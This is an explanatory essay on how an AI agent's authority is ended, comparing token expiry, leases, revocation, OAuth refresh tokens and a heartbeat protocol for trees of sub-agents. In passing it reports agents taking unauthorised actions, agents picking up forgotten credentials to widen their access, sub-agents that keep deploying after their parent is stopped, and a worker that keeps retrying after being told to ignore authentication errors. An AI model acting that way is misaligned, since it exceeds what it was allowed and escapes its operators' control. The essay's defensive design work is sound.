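# Expiry, leases and just-in-time grants as alternatives to revoking an agent's authority

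## How an agent's authority comes to an end

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a tool to call, reads the result, and chooses again until it reaches a goal that a person has set. To change anything outside itself, such as a file, a customer database or a running website, the agent needs authority, meaning the ability to make another system do something. That authority can end when somebody withdraws it or when it reaches a time limit set at the start by whoever granted it. Computer security has long used both methods for human users and ordinary server programs. Agents are a different kind of holder, and organisations that deploy them now have to choose one method or combine the two.

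In February 2026 the NCCoE, the applied security centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke the keys that agents use, and whether the data identifying an agent should last only as long as its task. The comments fed into *Back to the Future*, a NIST post that Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo published on 27 August 2026. Fisher and Galluzzo present agents as an old problem on a larger scale. They describe many of the weaknesses as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades", including shared passwords, keys that never expire, and access much broader than the work requires. They also observe that short-lived agents are already common, but that many of the people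 deploying them have not realised that the agents' credentials should be equally short-lived.

A second NIST post followed on 27 October with ten design tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these would keep an agent's access "minimal, temporary and revocable". A designer who accepts the tenets still has to decide how long access should last, how quickly someone can revoke it, and how far either expiry or revocation can substitute for the other.

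### A deployment token at 14:07

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a company's web shop and release the fix. The agent holds a token, a string of characters that lets it deploy to production, replacing the program customers are using. The agent received the token at 13:30, and the token expires at 14:30. At 14:07, the engineer wants to end the agent's authority to deploy.

The engineer's decision that this agent may deploy this application until 14:30 is a grant. A grant gives a holder some authority and sets its scope and when it ends. The token is a credential, the data a holder presents to show that it has a grant. The company's identity service is the issuer, which recorded the grant and handed out the token. The deployment service is the enforcement point, which accepts or refuses each request the agent makes with the token. A real company has many enforcement points,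 and other companies run some of them.

The grant and the credential are distinct, and either can exist without the other. The engineer can withdraw the grant while copies of the token remain on three machines. If the agent loses its token while the grant still stands, the issuer can provide another.

The lifetime of a credential, T, is the time from its issue to its expiry, here a realistic sixty minutes. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reported that final guidance from September 2026 recommends a validity of at most one hour and covers agents that use signed tokens. The guidance is voluntary unless a policy or contract makes it binding.

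A lease is a grant for a fixed term that ends by itself unless the holder renews it. The engineer has given the agent a lease if the agent may return to the issuer shortly before 14:30 and obtain another hour. Revoking a grant means withdrawing it before it expires, which is what the engineer wants to do at 14:07. Revocation takes some time to have effect, and the revocation delay, L, is the time from the decision to revoke until every enforcement point refuses the grant.

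The engineer ultimately cares about the exposure gap, the time during which authority still works although it should have ended. If the revocation reaches the deployment service in two minutes, the gap closes at 14:09. If the company has no way to revoke the token, the gap closes at 14:30, after 23 minutes. The gap may also have opened before anybody made a decision. If the agent had finished its release at 13:52, its authority should have ended then, and the gap would already be 15 minutes long by 14:07. The length of the gap is only a first measure of the harm, which depends on how many deployments fit into that time. Closing the gap does not undo a deployment that the agent has already started.

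### Why a withdrawn token can go on working

The engineer cannot just switch the token off. Whether that is possible depends on how the token works, which the company decided long before 14:07. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the two main designs. It is the revocation standard for OAuth, a widely used framework through which a person lets one program act on their behalf at another service.

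In one design the token is a handle, a reference to a record that the issuer keeps. The handle itself carries no information, so the enforcement point queries the issuer every time a holder presents one. To revoke the token, the issuer cancels the record, and the next query fails.

In the other design the token is self-contained. It carries the terms of the grant in its own text, together with a digital signature, a value that the issuer computes from that text with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key. An enforcement point that holds the public key can therefore reach a decision alone:

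1. It checks that the signature fits the text and comes from a key that it trusts.
2. It checks that the text names the right issuer, and names this service as the one the token is for.
3. It checks that the present time falls within the validity period.
4. It compares the scope of the grant with the request.

The September guidance recommends the same checks on key, issuer, audience and validity period, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

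Suppose the deployment token is of this kind, and the engineer marks the grant as withdrawn at 14:07. This changes the issuer's record but not the token. When the agent presents the token at 14:08, the signature is still valid, the names are still right, the scope still covers a deployment, and the token does not expire until 14:30. The deployment service accepts the request, and this is not an error, because none of its checks depends on the withdrawal. The signature is evidence only that the issuer approved the grant at 13:30, not that the approval still stands.

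According to the September guidance, tokens that a service can validate without a central check cannot always be revoked across a whole system. *Revoking Access*, a guide for developers who run OAuth services, states that if enforcement points share no information with any other system, the only option is to wait for the outstanding tokens to expire and to block requests for new ones.

Companies accept this limitation because the alternative, a handle, requires a query for every request, which adds delay and makes each deployment depend on the issuer being reachable. As *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0* explains, tokens exist in part to spare systems constant revalidation. In one intermediate design, the issuer can send its enforcement points a list of revoked tokens, and each enforcement point can consult its own copy. A revoked token then works until the list arrives. The OAuth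 standard requires the issuer to invalidate a revoked token immediately, but it acknowledges that some servers may know of the invalidation while others do not. Lodderstedt and colleagues treat the stored data and messages that revocation requires as a consequence of the security that a system's designers want. This seems right, and it means that an engineer can revoke a token quickly only if the system was already built to allow it.

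### Three reasons for ending authority

So far, the engineer's reason for wanting the power gone has not mattered. There are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

The task may be finished. The repair is live and the agent no longer needs its token. A few more minutes of validity are unlikely to hurt anyone, but nothing alerts people when a job ends well, so a token that someone has to withdraw may stay valid for months until somebody finds it. The OAuth revocation standard mainly addresses this case. It lets a program tell the issuer that it no longer needs a token. The standard says that cleaning up abandoned tokens makes abuse less likely, but it does not claim to provide general protection against theft.

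The credential may have reached someone else. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. In August 2025 attackers stole the OAuth tokens of Drift, Salesloft's AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky, who recounts the case for the security vendor Netskope in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, stresses that the tokens carried broad access that customers rarely reviewed. Shutting down the chat agent would not by itself have disabled the stolen copies. Revocation cannot begin until someone notices the theft, but a token expires regardless. As a remedy for theft, NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that ties a token to a secret key held by its rightful owner, so that a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it.

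The agent itself may also be misbehaving, for example by using its own token to deploy code that nobody has tested. Proof of possession doesn't help, because the agent has the key. Expiry may not help much either if the agent holds a lease, because the agent can keep renewing it on schedule until the issuer refuses. But the engineer can stop the agent's process, which is of little use against a thief.

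Cases of this last kind have occurred. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by four AI laboratories between July and October 2026, of agents taking unauthorised actions. The author is an executive at the security company Mitiga, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The accounts also concern training and evaluation, not everyday deployments like the web shop, but they are enough to show that the engineer's worry is reasonable.

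Official guidance on incidents draws a similar line between theft and misbehaviour, though not in quite the same place. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a document that NIST and two other US agencies published on 16 October 2026 separates incidents in which a computer system is the target from "control incidents", in which the AI system is the source. The agencies exclude from the second group anything an agent does because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Who inspired the action makes no difference to ending authority, though the exclusion may well be sensible for assigning causes. An agent under an attacker's influence still holds the real token and the real key, so the engineer has to deal with it like any other misbehaving agent.

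At 14:07 the engineer may not know which reason applies. If the deployment service receives only the token, an unexpected deployment looks the same in its log whether a thief or the agent used the token. But any comparison between expiry and revocation has to specify the reason, because a method that works very well for finished tasks can be nearly useless against a misbehaving agent.

### What is different about agents

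All of this also applies to human employees and to fixed services, such as a script that builds the company's software every night, since either can hold a deployment token. Agents differ from both in several ways that affect how their authority should end.

NIST notes that agents can operate at far greater speed and scale than humans. In 23 minutes, an employee might manage one or two deployments, while an agent could send hundreds of requests. A permission lifetime that a company chose for employees may therefore be far too long for an agent.

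Agents also run unattended. Kovalsky says an agent authenticates once and then acts by itself for the rest of the session, without producing the kind of signal that would prompt a fresh check. This weakens any method that relies on a person to notice trouble and start a revocation. Asking a person to approve each step can also fail. The August post warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests begin to click "allow" by reflex.

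A nightly script is fast and unattended too, but its programmers fixed what it would do. In their research survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) regard this as a basic difference, because an agent works out what to do as it runs and its plan is often incomplete when a person gives it authority. The engineer cannot easily write a narrow grant for steps that nobody has foreseen. An agent may also come across forgotten credentials and use them to extend its access, a possibility that NIST also raises. Cancelling the deployment token would then leave the agent with any other credentials it had found.

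A coding agent may also delegate part of its authority to a second agent that it starts to run tests. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed plan. An engineer who revokes the parent's token also has to revoke the second agent's, which they may not know exists.

Finally, agents can easily expose secrets. People often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, according to the August post, and agents routinely read and write such files. A token that enters the model's context, the text it works from, can end up in a log or in a message to another tool. The OpenID Foundation (2026), responding to a NIST inquiry, described users in many industries giving agents their own passwords, tokens and session cookies, and called this the most pressing security threat to agent systems today. If the coding agent is working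 under the engineer's own login, there is no separate grant to end at 14:07, and revoking the login locks out the engineer too. Ending an agent's authority cleanly, by any method, therefore all but requires that the agent have its own credential.

These are mostly differences of degree. Companies were leaking keys into logs well before they had agents, and only an agent's improvised course of action looks like a difference in kind. The differences also don't all favour one method. If an agent runs unattended, that is a reason to prefer authority that ends without human action, but it also means nobody is there to renew the authority if it ends halfway through a long job.

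### Five positions

The simplest position is to let authority expire. The issuer gives the agent a credential that lasts minutes, and the engineer only has to make sure that nothing renews it. OAuth usually combines expiry with revocable renewal. The agent presents a short-lived access token to services and uses a separate refresh token, which the issuer can cancel, to get the next access token. Those who favour revocation on demand want the engineer's decision at 14:07 to reach every enforcement point as fast as possible, however much lifetime the token has left. Just-in-time access removes standing access, the authority that a holder has all the time whether it uses it or not, so the agent could deploy at 14:07 only if it had recently requested and received a grant. A task-scoped grant ends when the work is done, not only at a set time. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans,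 AI agents don’t care*, an opinion piece promoting a product of the vendor Curity, proposes authorisation that disappears once the agent has completed its task.

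## The case for letting authority expire: leases and short-lived credentials

The theory behind expiry comes from work on file caching in the 1980s, when many workstations had no disk and fetched every file from a shared server. To save time, a workstation kept a copy, or cache, of each file, but the copy went out of date as soon as somebody changed the file elsewhere. The workstation could check with the server before every use, which was slow, or rely on the server to announce every change, which failed whenever a message got lost. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed having the server guarantee that nobody would change the file for a few seconds, during which the workstation could use its copy without checking.

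An agent's token resembles such a copy. It reproduces the issuer's decision of 13:30, and the engineer's withdrawal at 14:07 changes the original. The details of the file system matter because short-lived credentials keep only half of its design.

### How a lease on a file works

Gray and Cheriton give the example of a workstation on which somebody is preparing a document with LaTeX, a typesetting program.

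1. The user runs LaTeX for the first time. The server sends the program file together with a lease of ten seconds.
2. Five seconds later the user runs LaTeX again. The lease is still valid, so the workstation uses its copy and sends no message.
3. After the ten seconds have passed, the next run obliges the workstation to contact the server. The server extends the lease, and sends a new copy if the file has changed.
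4. An administrator installs a new version of LaTeX. The server holds this write back and asks every workstation with a current lease to approve it.
5. Each workstation that approves discards its copy. Once all of them have approved, the server carries out the write.
6. If a workstation doesn't answer, perhaps because it has crashed, the server waits until that workstation's lease has run out and then carries out the write.

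While a write is waiting, the server grants no new leases on the file, since a steady stream of readers could otherwise postpone the write forever.

The server may also crash and lose its record of the leases it has granted, but it must still honour them. The easiest solution is for the server to store only the longest term it has granted and to delay all writes for that long after it restarts. It could keep a full record on disk instead, but Gray and Cheriton doubted that the extra disk traffic would be worthwhile unless terms were much longer than the server takes to restart.

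Steps 4 and 5 amount to revocation, so the original lease combined revocation with expiry. The server recalls a lease early if it can reach the holder, and expiry limits the wait if it cannot. Recall takes milliseconds, regardless of the lease's term. If the deployment token used this full design, the issuer could end the agent's authority at 14:07, and the 14:30 expiry would serve only as a backstop.

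Recall works on files because the workstations are programmed to discard their copies when asked. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee excludes certain "Byzantine" failures, in which a machine behaves arbitrarily instead of stopping, so it does not cover a thief with a stolen token or an agent misusing its own. Asking either to give up the token achieves nothing, so the enforcement point has to check the expiry time itself.

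The wait also falls on a different party. In the file system, a change takes effect only once every holder has approved it or run out of time, so no workstation ever reads an outdated file, and the person who wants to write bears the delay. An engineer who withdraws a grant wants the change to take effect against the holder, who can keep using the grant during the ten seconds that were only a small inconvenience to the LaTeX administrator.

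### What a longer term saves

A short term means frequent renewals, and Gray and Cheriton worked out how many messages these require. Their model has one server, one file and N workstations. Each workstation reads the file R times a second and writes it W times a second, at random moments, and S workstations hold a copy when a write arrives. A message takes m_prop to cross the network, and a machine takes m_proc to send or receive it. ε is an allowance for disagreement between clocks.

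A lease that has the term ts at the server is worth slightly less at the workstation:

tc = max(0, ts − (m_prop + 2 m_proc) − ε)

Part of the term has passed by the time the lease arrives, and the workstation has to stop using it a little early in case its clock is slow. If the term is shorter than these deductions, the effective term tc is zero, and the lease does harm because writes still have to wait for approval and no read benefits. Similarly, a token that lasts less than its delivery time plus the clock error is useless when the agent receives it.

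In the model, a workstation contacts the server only when it wants to read the file and has no valid lease. The new lease then covers R·tc further reads on average, so one request serves 1 + R·tc reads. A request and its answer are two messages, and the server's load from renewals, in messages a second, is

2NR / (1 + R·tc)

A write costs S messages: one broadcast request for approval and S − 1 replies, since the writer has implicitly approved already. The N workstations make NW writes a second between them, which adds an approval load of NSW. With a term of zero, every read requires a check and the load is simply 2NR. Leases are an improvement if

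2NR > 2NR / (1 + R·tc) + NSW

Gray and Cheriton call 2R/(SW) the lease benefit factor, written here as a. Dividing the inequality by 2NR and substituting a shows that a must exceed 1 and tc must exceed 1/(R(a − 1)).

The factor a is twice the ratio of reads to writes, divided by the number of workstations sharing the file. Suppose ten workstations share a file, and each reads it 0.864 times a second and writes it once for every twenty reads. Then a is 2 × 20 / 10 = 4, and any effective term above 1/(0.864 × 3), about 0.39 seconds, reduces the load. If each writes once for every four reads, a is 0.8 and no term reduces the load.

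Gray and Cheriton measured the read rate of 0.864 a second by recording one workstation as it recompiled the file server of V, a research operating system. At that rate, a ten-second term cuts the renewal load to 1/(1 + 8.64) of its zero-term level, or about 10%. Renewal checks had made up 30% of the server's traffic at a zero term, so total traffic fell by 27%, to within 4.5% of what an infinite term would achieve. The same formula gives the other rows below.

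| Effective term | Renewal messages, relative to a term of zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 second | 54% |
| 10 seconds | 10% |
| 1 minute | 1.9% |
| 5 minutes | 0.4% |
| 1 hour | 0.03% |

At this rate of use, lengthening the lease from five minutes to an hour saves less than half a percent of the original load and makes the longest possible exposure gap twelve times as long. This strongly favors short terms, but the saving depends on R·tc, the number of uses that one lease covers. For an agent that presents its token once a minute, a ten-second lease eliminates only 14% of the checks, while a ten-minute lease eliminates 91%. The best lifetime also depends on the consequences of failures, which the formula leaves out.

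Parts of the model have little evidence behind them. The recording covered a single workstation, so it contained no writes to shared files, and the results for sharing were calculated, not measured. Gray and Cheriton also acknowledged that there was little experience with leases in practice. But real file use comes in bursts, and when they simulated the server with the recorded accesses, short terms did even better than the formula predicts. Slow networks make short terms less attractive. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, a ten-second term made responses 10.1% slower than an infinite term would, and a thirty-second term made them 3.6% slower.

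In the paper, a workstation can renew its leases before they run out so that no read has to wait, but an idle workstation then keeps renewing leases on files that nobody is reading. Similarly, if an agent's software renews its token on a schedule, the agent keeps its authority after its task is finished, for as long as the process runs. If the software renews the token only when the agent needs to make a request, that authority lapses within one term after the task ends.

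The other refinement concerns files such as standard commands and libraries, which made up almost half of the recorded reads and none of the writes. For these, Gray and Cheriton dropped recall. The server regularly broadcasts an extension that covers a whole directory of files. To change a file, it leaves the lease out of the next broadcast and waits for the current term to end. The server no longer needs a list of holders, and a change does not trigger many replies at once. Gray and Cheriton argued that little is lost by waiting, since with so many workstations at least one would probably be unreachable and the server would have to wait anyway. Short-lived credentials follow this version of the lease, in that the issuer ends authority by declining to extend it.

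### A holder that acts too late

All of this relies on clocks. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may allow a write while a workstation is still entitled to its copy, and a workstation whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that has ended. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. Gray and Cheriton considered clock failures much rarer than crashes. They noted that clocks don't have to agree on the time of day if their drift has a known limit and the server sends the term as a duration.

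A signed token usually gives its expiry as a time of day, so the clocks at both ends matter. If an agent's token should expire at 14:30, a deployment service whose clock is ten minutes slow will accept it until 14:40. An issuer whose clock is ten minutes fast has the same effect, because it writes 14:40 into the token.

Even with accurate clocks, a program can act on an expired lease if it pauses between checking the lease and acting. The operating system may suspend it, or its language runtime may halt it to reclaim memory. When the program resumes, it doesn't repeat the check. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, criticised Redlock, an algorithm that uses the Redis database to give one program at a time exclusive use of a resource. As Redisson's *What Is the Redlock Algorithm?* summarises his argument, an occasional overlap between holders is acceptable if the lock exists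 only to avoid duplicate work, but a lock that depends on timing isn't safe enough if two simultaneous holders would corrupt data.

The fix is to number the leases and have the resource check the numbers. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes such a mechanism in Google's lock service, which had by then been in use for more than a year. The holder of a Chubby lock can ask for a sequencer, a string containing the lock's name and a generation number, and send it with each request to another server. Kleppmann's version, the fencing token, is just a number that increases each time a program acquires the lock.

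Suppose two coding agents take turns to deploy the web shop, and only the agents' own software checks whether a lease is still valid.

1. At 14:29:50 agent A's software checks its lease, number 7, and finds ten seconds left. The operating system then suspends the process.
2. At 14:30:00 lease 7 ends.
3. At 14:30:05 the issuer gives agent B lease number 8.
4. At 14:30:10 agent B deploys a new version and sends the number 8. The deployment service records 8 as the highest number it has received.
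5. At 14:30:20 agent A's process resumes and sends its own deployment with the number 7. The service refuses it, because 7 is lower than 8.

Without the numbers, agent A's older version would have replaced agent B's. The dispute over Redlock continued, and Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, defended the algorithm as safe in practice. But according to *The Redlock Algorithm*, he and his critic agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them.

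Fencing doesn't fully solve the engineer's problem, because it stops a former holder only after a successor has sent a higher number. If the engineer withdraws lease 7 and no agent takes over, the highest number on record stays at 7, and agent A's late deployment goes through. It also goes through if agent A resumes at 14:30:08, before agent B has sent anything. To prevent this, somebody has to send the deployment service a higher number, or the service has to check with the issuer, and both are forms of revocation. Chubby does let a server compare a sequencer with the lock's current state. It also has a cruder method for servers that cannot check sequencers. It keeps a lock out of use for a fixed time after its holder fails, so that late requests can arrive before there is a new holder.

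A signed token avoids the simplest form of the problem because the deployment service checks the expiry time when the request arrives. Agent A's request at 14:30:20 fails even if agent A's software found the token still valid half a minute earlier. The pause matters only if it occurs between the service's check and the deployment.

### Carrying the idea over to certificates

Kerberos, a network login system that MIT developed in the 1980s, put time limits on authority from early on. Its server gives a user a ticket that contains its time of issue and lifetime, and the service that receives the ticket checks these against its own clock. When the ticket expires, the user needs a new one.

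The argument that expiry could replace revocation outright came later, from public-key certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a certain person, or that whoever holds the key may do a certain thing. It can become false before it expires, for instance if the person loses their job. The usual response was a certificate revocation list, a signed list of withdrawn certificates that the issuer might publish once a week and that everybody who accepted its certificates had to download. (Web browsers had trouble with revocation for years, and as ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) recounts, Chrome's developers switched off online checks in most cases.)

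*Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (Rivest, 1998) concludes that we can, with qualifications. Rivest's main argument is that the party that accepts a certificate should decide how recent the evidence must be, because that party bears the risk if the evidence is out of date. For example, an electronic badge-checker for a sensitive room could let in someone the company dismissed yesterday. It may therefore need evidence of employment that is at most a day old, which a weekly list cannot provide. Rivest considers periodic lists wrong in principle because the issuer sets their timing.

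He added that the person presenting the certificate should obtain the evidence, since they can contact the issuer as easily as the accepting party can and may be able to reuse the result elsewhere. The accepting server, which may be overloaded, only has to reply that the evidence is too old, and can then drop the request until the person returns. The simplest fresh evidence is a newly issued certificate, which an employee who has just lost their job will not be able to get.

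In the web shop, the deployment service would accept an hour-old token from an agent reading a log, but would require one issued within the last two minutes for a release to production. The issuer would no longer set a single lifetime T for every purpose. Many signed tokens already include their time of issue, so an enforcement point could apply such a rule without a new kind of token. The agent would only need to fetch a fresh token before each release.

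Rivest also wanted certificates to be clearer about what the issuer guarantees. An ordinary certificate is good until its expiry date unless the accepting party hears otherwise, which he considered not very useful. In SPKI/SDSI, a system he had helped to design, a certificate was good until its expiry date and nobody had to check anything. His proposal lay in between, with a certificate that passes through three phases:

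- Until a first date the issuer guarantees it.
- Until a second date it is probably still good. Somebody with little at stake may accept it, while a more careful party can demand a newer one.
- After the second date nobody should accept it.

The guaranteed phase spares the issuer needless requests, but the issuer cannot withdraw the authority during that time. If 14:07 falls within the guaranteed phase of the agent's token, the engineer has to wait for the phase to end. Rivest conceded that issuers might be tempted to choose overly long periods, which would expose others to undue risk.

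He treated stolen keys separately. A certificate stating that Alice works for the company remains true after somebody copies her key, so in his scheme the issuer does not revoke it. Instead, Alice publishes a message, signed with the stolen key itself, declaring that the key should no longer be trusted. A network of bureaus collects these messages. On request, a bureau gives a key's owner a signed statement that it has received no evidence of loss or theft since the owner registered the key. An accepting party can demand a recent statement.

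This gets rid of the lists, but I don't think it gets rid of revocation. The bureau refuses to issue its next statement only because somebody has reported the theft, and the dismissed employee fails to get a new certificate only because somebody has informed the issuer. The gain is that somebody now has to notify only one issuer or bureau instead of every enforcement point.

McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”*, replied that some of Rivest's objections apply to the settings he assumed, not to the lists themselves. They examined three kinds of environment and found that in some of them lists are the most efficient way to distribute revocation information. They also proposed a list-based scheme, called revocation on demand, to deliver that information promptly. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment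 in Certificate Revocation*, commented on both papers and blamed a flawed understanding of revocation for schemes that were needlessly costly, complex and confusing.

Much of this disagreement is about efficiency. If a company has a million long-lived certificates and withdraws twenty a week, publishing a list of twenty entries takes far less work than reissuing a million certificates every day. Rivest's approach tends to suit agents better, because an agent that runs for half an hour needs a new credential at the start anyway, and one or two renewals add little work. His rule about who should set the age limit applies to both approaches. A deployment service can require a revocation list, like a token, to be no more than two minutes old.

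### Short-lived identities for running programs

SPIFFE, a widely used set of open standards for giving identities to workloads (running programs, such as one service in a company's data centre), relies on short-lived credentials. In SPIRE, software that implements the standards, a helper program on each machine identifies each workload, obtains a certificate for it, and replaces the certificate before it expires. Nobody has to store a permanent password in a configuration file, where an agent could read it.

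*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the typical lifetime of SPIFFE certificates as one hour and describes their revocation as passive. The operator stops renewing a certificate and waits for it to expire, so the exposure gap can be as long as the remaining lifetime. This is true of the certificate but slightly unfair to the system as a whole, because the certificate only identifies the calling workload, and the service receiving the call decides what that workload may do. An operator who controls the service can change its rules and lock the workload out while the certificate is still valid. This is much harder with fifty services under several owners, and the one-hour lifetime matters in that case.

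### Heartbeats for a tree of agents

Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, aims to reduce that hour to seconds for agents that start other agents. In his example, a coding assistant starts fifty sub-agents to patch a company's code, each with a token that lasts an hour. The assistant begins to produce insecure patches and the operator stops it, but the sub-agents keep changing and deploying code until their tokens expire. He calls them zombie agents, and the time during which they can still act the zombie window. This window is the revocation delay L, counted from when the operator stops the assistant.

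His protocol makes the authority of every descendant depend on a regular signal from its parent:

1. The parent agent has a key that it uses only for heartbeats, which are short signed messages. When it creates a child, it derives the child's own key and gives the child a credential that is tied to the parent's heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, in the recommended setting, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second interval and sends the result to its children.
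3. When a child makes a request, the enforcement point sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The enforcement point checks by its own clock that the heartbeat is at most three intervals old. It then checks the parent's signature, the tie between child and parent, and the child's signature.

The enforcement point needs only a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can do all this while cut off from the issuer. To end the children's authority, the operator stops the parent and doesn't need to notify anyone. If the parent stops at 14:07:04, its last heartbeat belongs to the interval that began at 14:07:00. The deployment service accepts that heartbeat through the interval that begins at 14:07:30 and refuses it from 14:07:40, 36 seconds after the parent stopped. The longest possible gap is the maximum age plus one interval plus the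 clock error ε, or 30 + 10 + ε seconds.

This is a lease with a very short term, and Deochake cites Gray and Cheriton as a forerunner. The closest match in their paper is the broadcast that extends the leases on a whole directory. One heartbeat renews every child at once, so the parent signs equally often for ten children or a thousand. The token can then have a 24-hour expiry time, because the heartbeat determines whether it works.

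Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on a comparison with a one-hour token that nobody can revoke (40 seconds against 3,600). The improvement over his other baseline, certificates that last five minutes, is 7.5-fold. He also lists a delay of 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth introspection, in which the enforcement point queries the issuer, although a query before every request would detect a withdrawal at once. The heartbeat's clearest advantage is therefore over systems that have lost their connection or are configured not to query the issuer.

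In tests of the protocol alone, the children lost access after 39.2 seconds, within the 40-second limit. With two-second heartbeats, they lost access after 7.8 seconds, within the 8-second limit. One test with three generations took 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit, though Deochake counts it as a pass. In a larger tree of 49 agents on four levels, all the descendants lost access within 16 seconds of the root's shutdown, under the 20-second limit.

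He also ran five worker agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and killed the agent that directed them. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls during the 44.7 seconds he observed. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards. Both groups made about four calls a second, a rate that would have allowed some 14,000 in a full hour. In another test, he told a worker to ignore all authentication errors. It made 20 more calls despite software filters on its inputs and outputs. With heartbeats, the worker kept trying, but the enforcement point refused all ten attempts made after the window had closed. This was expected, since the decision no longer depends on anything the agent reads or writes.

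These results come from a preprint by a single author, who ran the benchmarks on one desktop-class computer. The added time was small, at 0.71% over five typical tasks, but he has not tested the protocol across several regions on real infrastructure. Another preprint, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), credits the protocol with establishing revocation that passes from parents to descendants, under its assumptions about timing and keys.

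Those assumptions exclude several cases an engineer might worry about. Somebody still has to notice that the parent is misbehaving, and the time this takes adds to the forty seconds. A thief who obtains the parent's heartbeat key can produce heartbeats until the operator sends every enforcement point a new key, which is ordinary revocation. Deochake recommends keeping the heartbeat key in protected hardware. A thief who copies a child's key can act alongside the child as long as the parent is running. In Deochake's test, the thief and the child both lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation.

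The method for removing a single child looks weaker than he suggests. The parent is supposed to stop sending that child heartbeats, but all the children receive the same heartbeat, and the published checks would not stop an excluded child from using one it got from a sibling. One of the distribution methods he supports even has agents forward heartbeats to each other. This weakness makes no difference if the child has crashed or is obedient, but a misbehaving child could keep its authority until the operator stopped the whole family.

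The short term also makes the system less reliable. If heartbeats fail to arrive for forty seconds, every child stops, including those doing useful work. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical tasks. Occasional losses are less serious. In his simulation, the enforcement point wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when a tenth of all heartbeats were lost. For longer interruptions, he suggests giving children some heartbeats in advance or adding a grace period. Both let a child act for longer after its parent has stopped. A grace period of three intervals raises the limit from 40 seconds to 70, as would an enforcement point clock that is thirty seconds slow.

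## OAuth's combination: short access tokens and a revocable refresh token

Because one heartbeat renews a family of agents, it is hard to stop one agent without stopping the others. In OAuth, each program instead renews its own authority by sending the issuer its refresh token and getting a new short-lived access token. If the issuer has revoked the refresh token, the revocation takes effect when the program next tries to renew.

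### Two tokens with different destinations

OAuth replaced the practice of giving one's password to other programs. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from another website. If she gives the printing service her password, it can reach her whole account until she changes the password, and changing it also shuts out every other program that uses it. With OAuth, she logs in at the issuer, which gives the printing service a separate credential.

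Hardt distinguishes four roles. The resource owner grants access, the client uses it, the authorization server issues the tokens, and the resource server holds what the client accesses. In the web shop, the engineer is the resource owner and the agent's software is the client. The company's identity service is the authorization server (called the issuer here), and the deployment service is the resource server, one of the enforcement points.

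Under the first version of OAuth, services typically issued access tokens that lasted a year or indefinitely, according to *Short-lived tokens with Long-lived authorizations*. This was convenient for developers, but when a user removed an application, the service had to stop accepting its tokens as soon as possible. That could mean building new connections between separate parts of the service's system.

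In OAuth 2.0, the client sends services only an access token, which can have a shorter life and a narrower scope than the grant behind it. The client sends the refresh token, which represents the whole grant, only to the issuer. *Access Token Lifetime* explains that short-lived access tokens force an application to keep returning to the issuer, and each return is a chance to end its access.

### From approval to the last accepted request

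Suppose the company uses this design for its coding agent, with a self-contained access token that lasts 60 minutes.

1. At 14:00 the engineer approves the agent. The issuer records the grant and sends the agent's software access token A1, which expires at 15:00, and refresh token R1.
2. At 14:05 the agent deploys with A1. The deployment service checks the token by itself and contacts nobody.
3. At 14:07 the engineer revokes the grant, and the issuer cancels R1 in its records.
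4. At 14:08 the agent deploys again. The service accepts A1 exactly as it did at 14:05.
5. At 14:59 the agent makes its last successful deployment.
6. At 15:00 A1 expires. The agent's software sends R1 to the issuer, which refuses it.

The exposure gap is 53 minutes, the time A1 had left at 14:07 before it expired. If the agent's software had refreshed early, at 14:06, the new token would have lasted until 15:06 and the gap would have been 59 minutes. With five-minute tokens and a refresh at 14:05, the gap would have been three minutes.

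The gap can slightly exceed one token lifetime if the issuer runs on several servers and some of them receive the revocation late. If the agent sends R1 at 14:07:20 to a server that has not yet received the revocation, it gets a token that works until 15:07:20, so a twenty-second delay at the issuer extends the agent's authority by more than seven minutes.

The engineer also has to revoke the refresh token, R1. If the engineer cancels only the access token, A1, the issuer may leave R1 valid, and the agent can exchange it for a new access token. Lodderstedt and colleagues require every issuer that follows their standard to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommend supporting it for access tokens. An issuer that supports both should cancel all of a grant's access tokens when it cancels the refresh token. The deployment service can still accept a cancelled access token if the token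 is self-contained and the service checks it without contacting the issuer.

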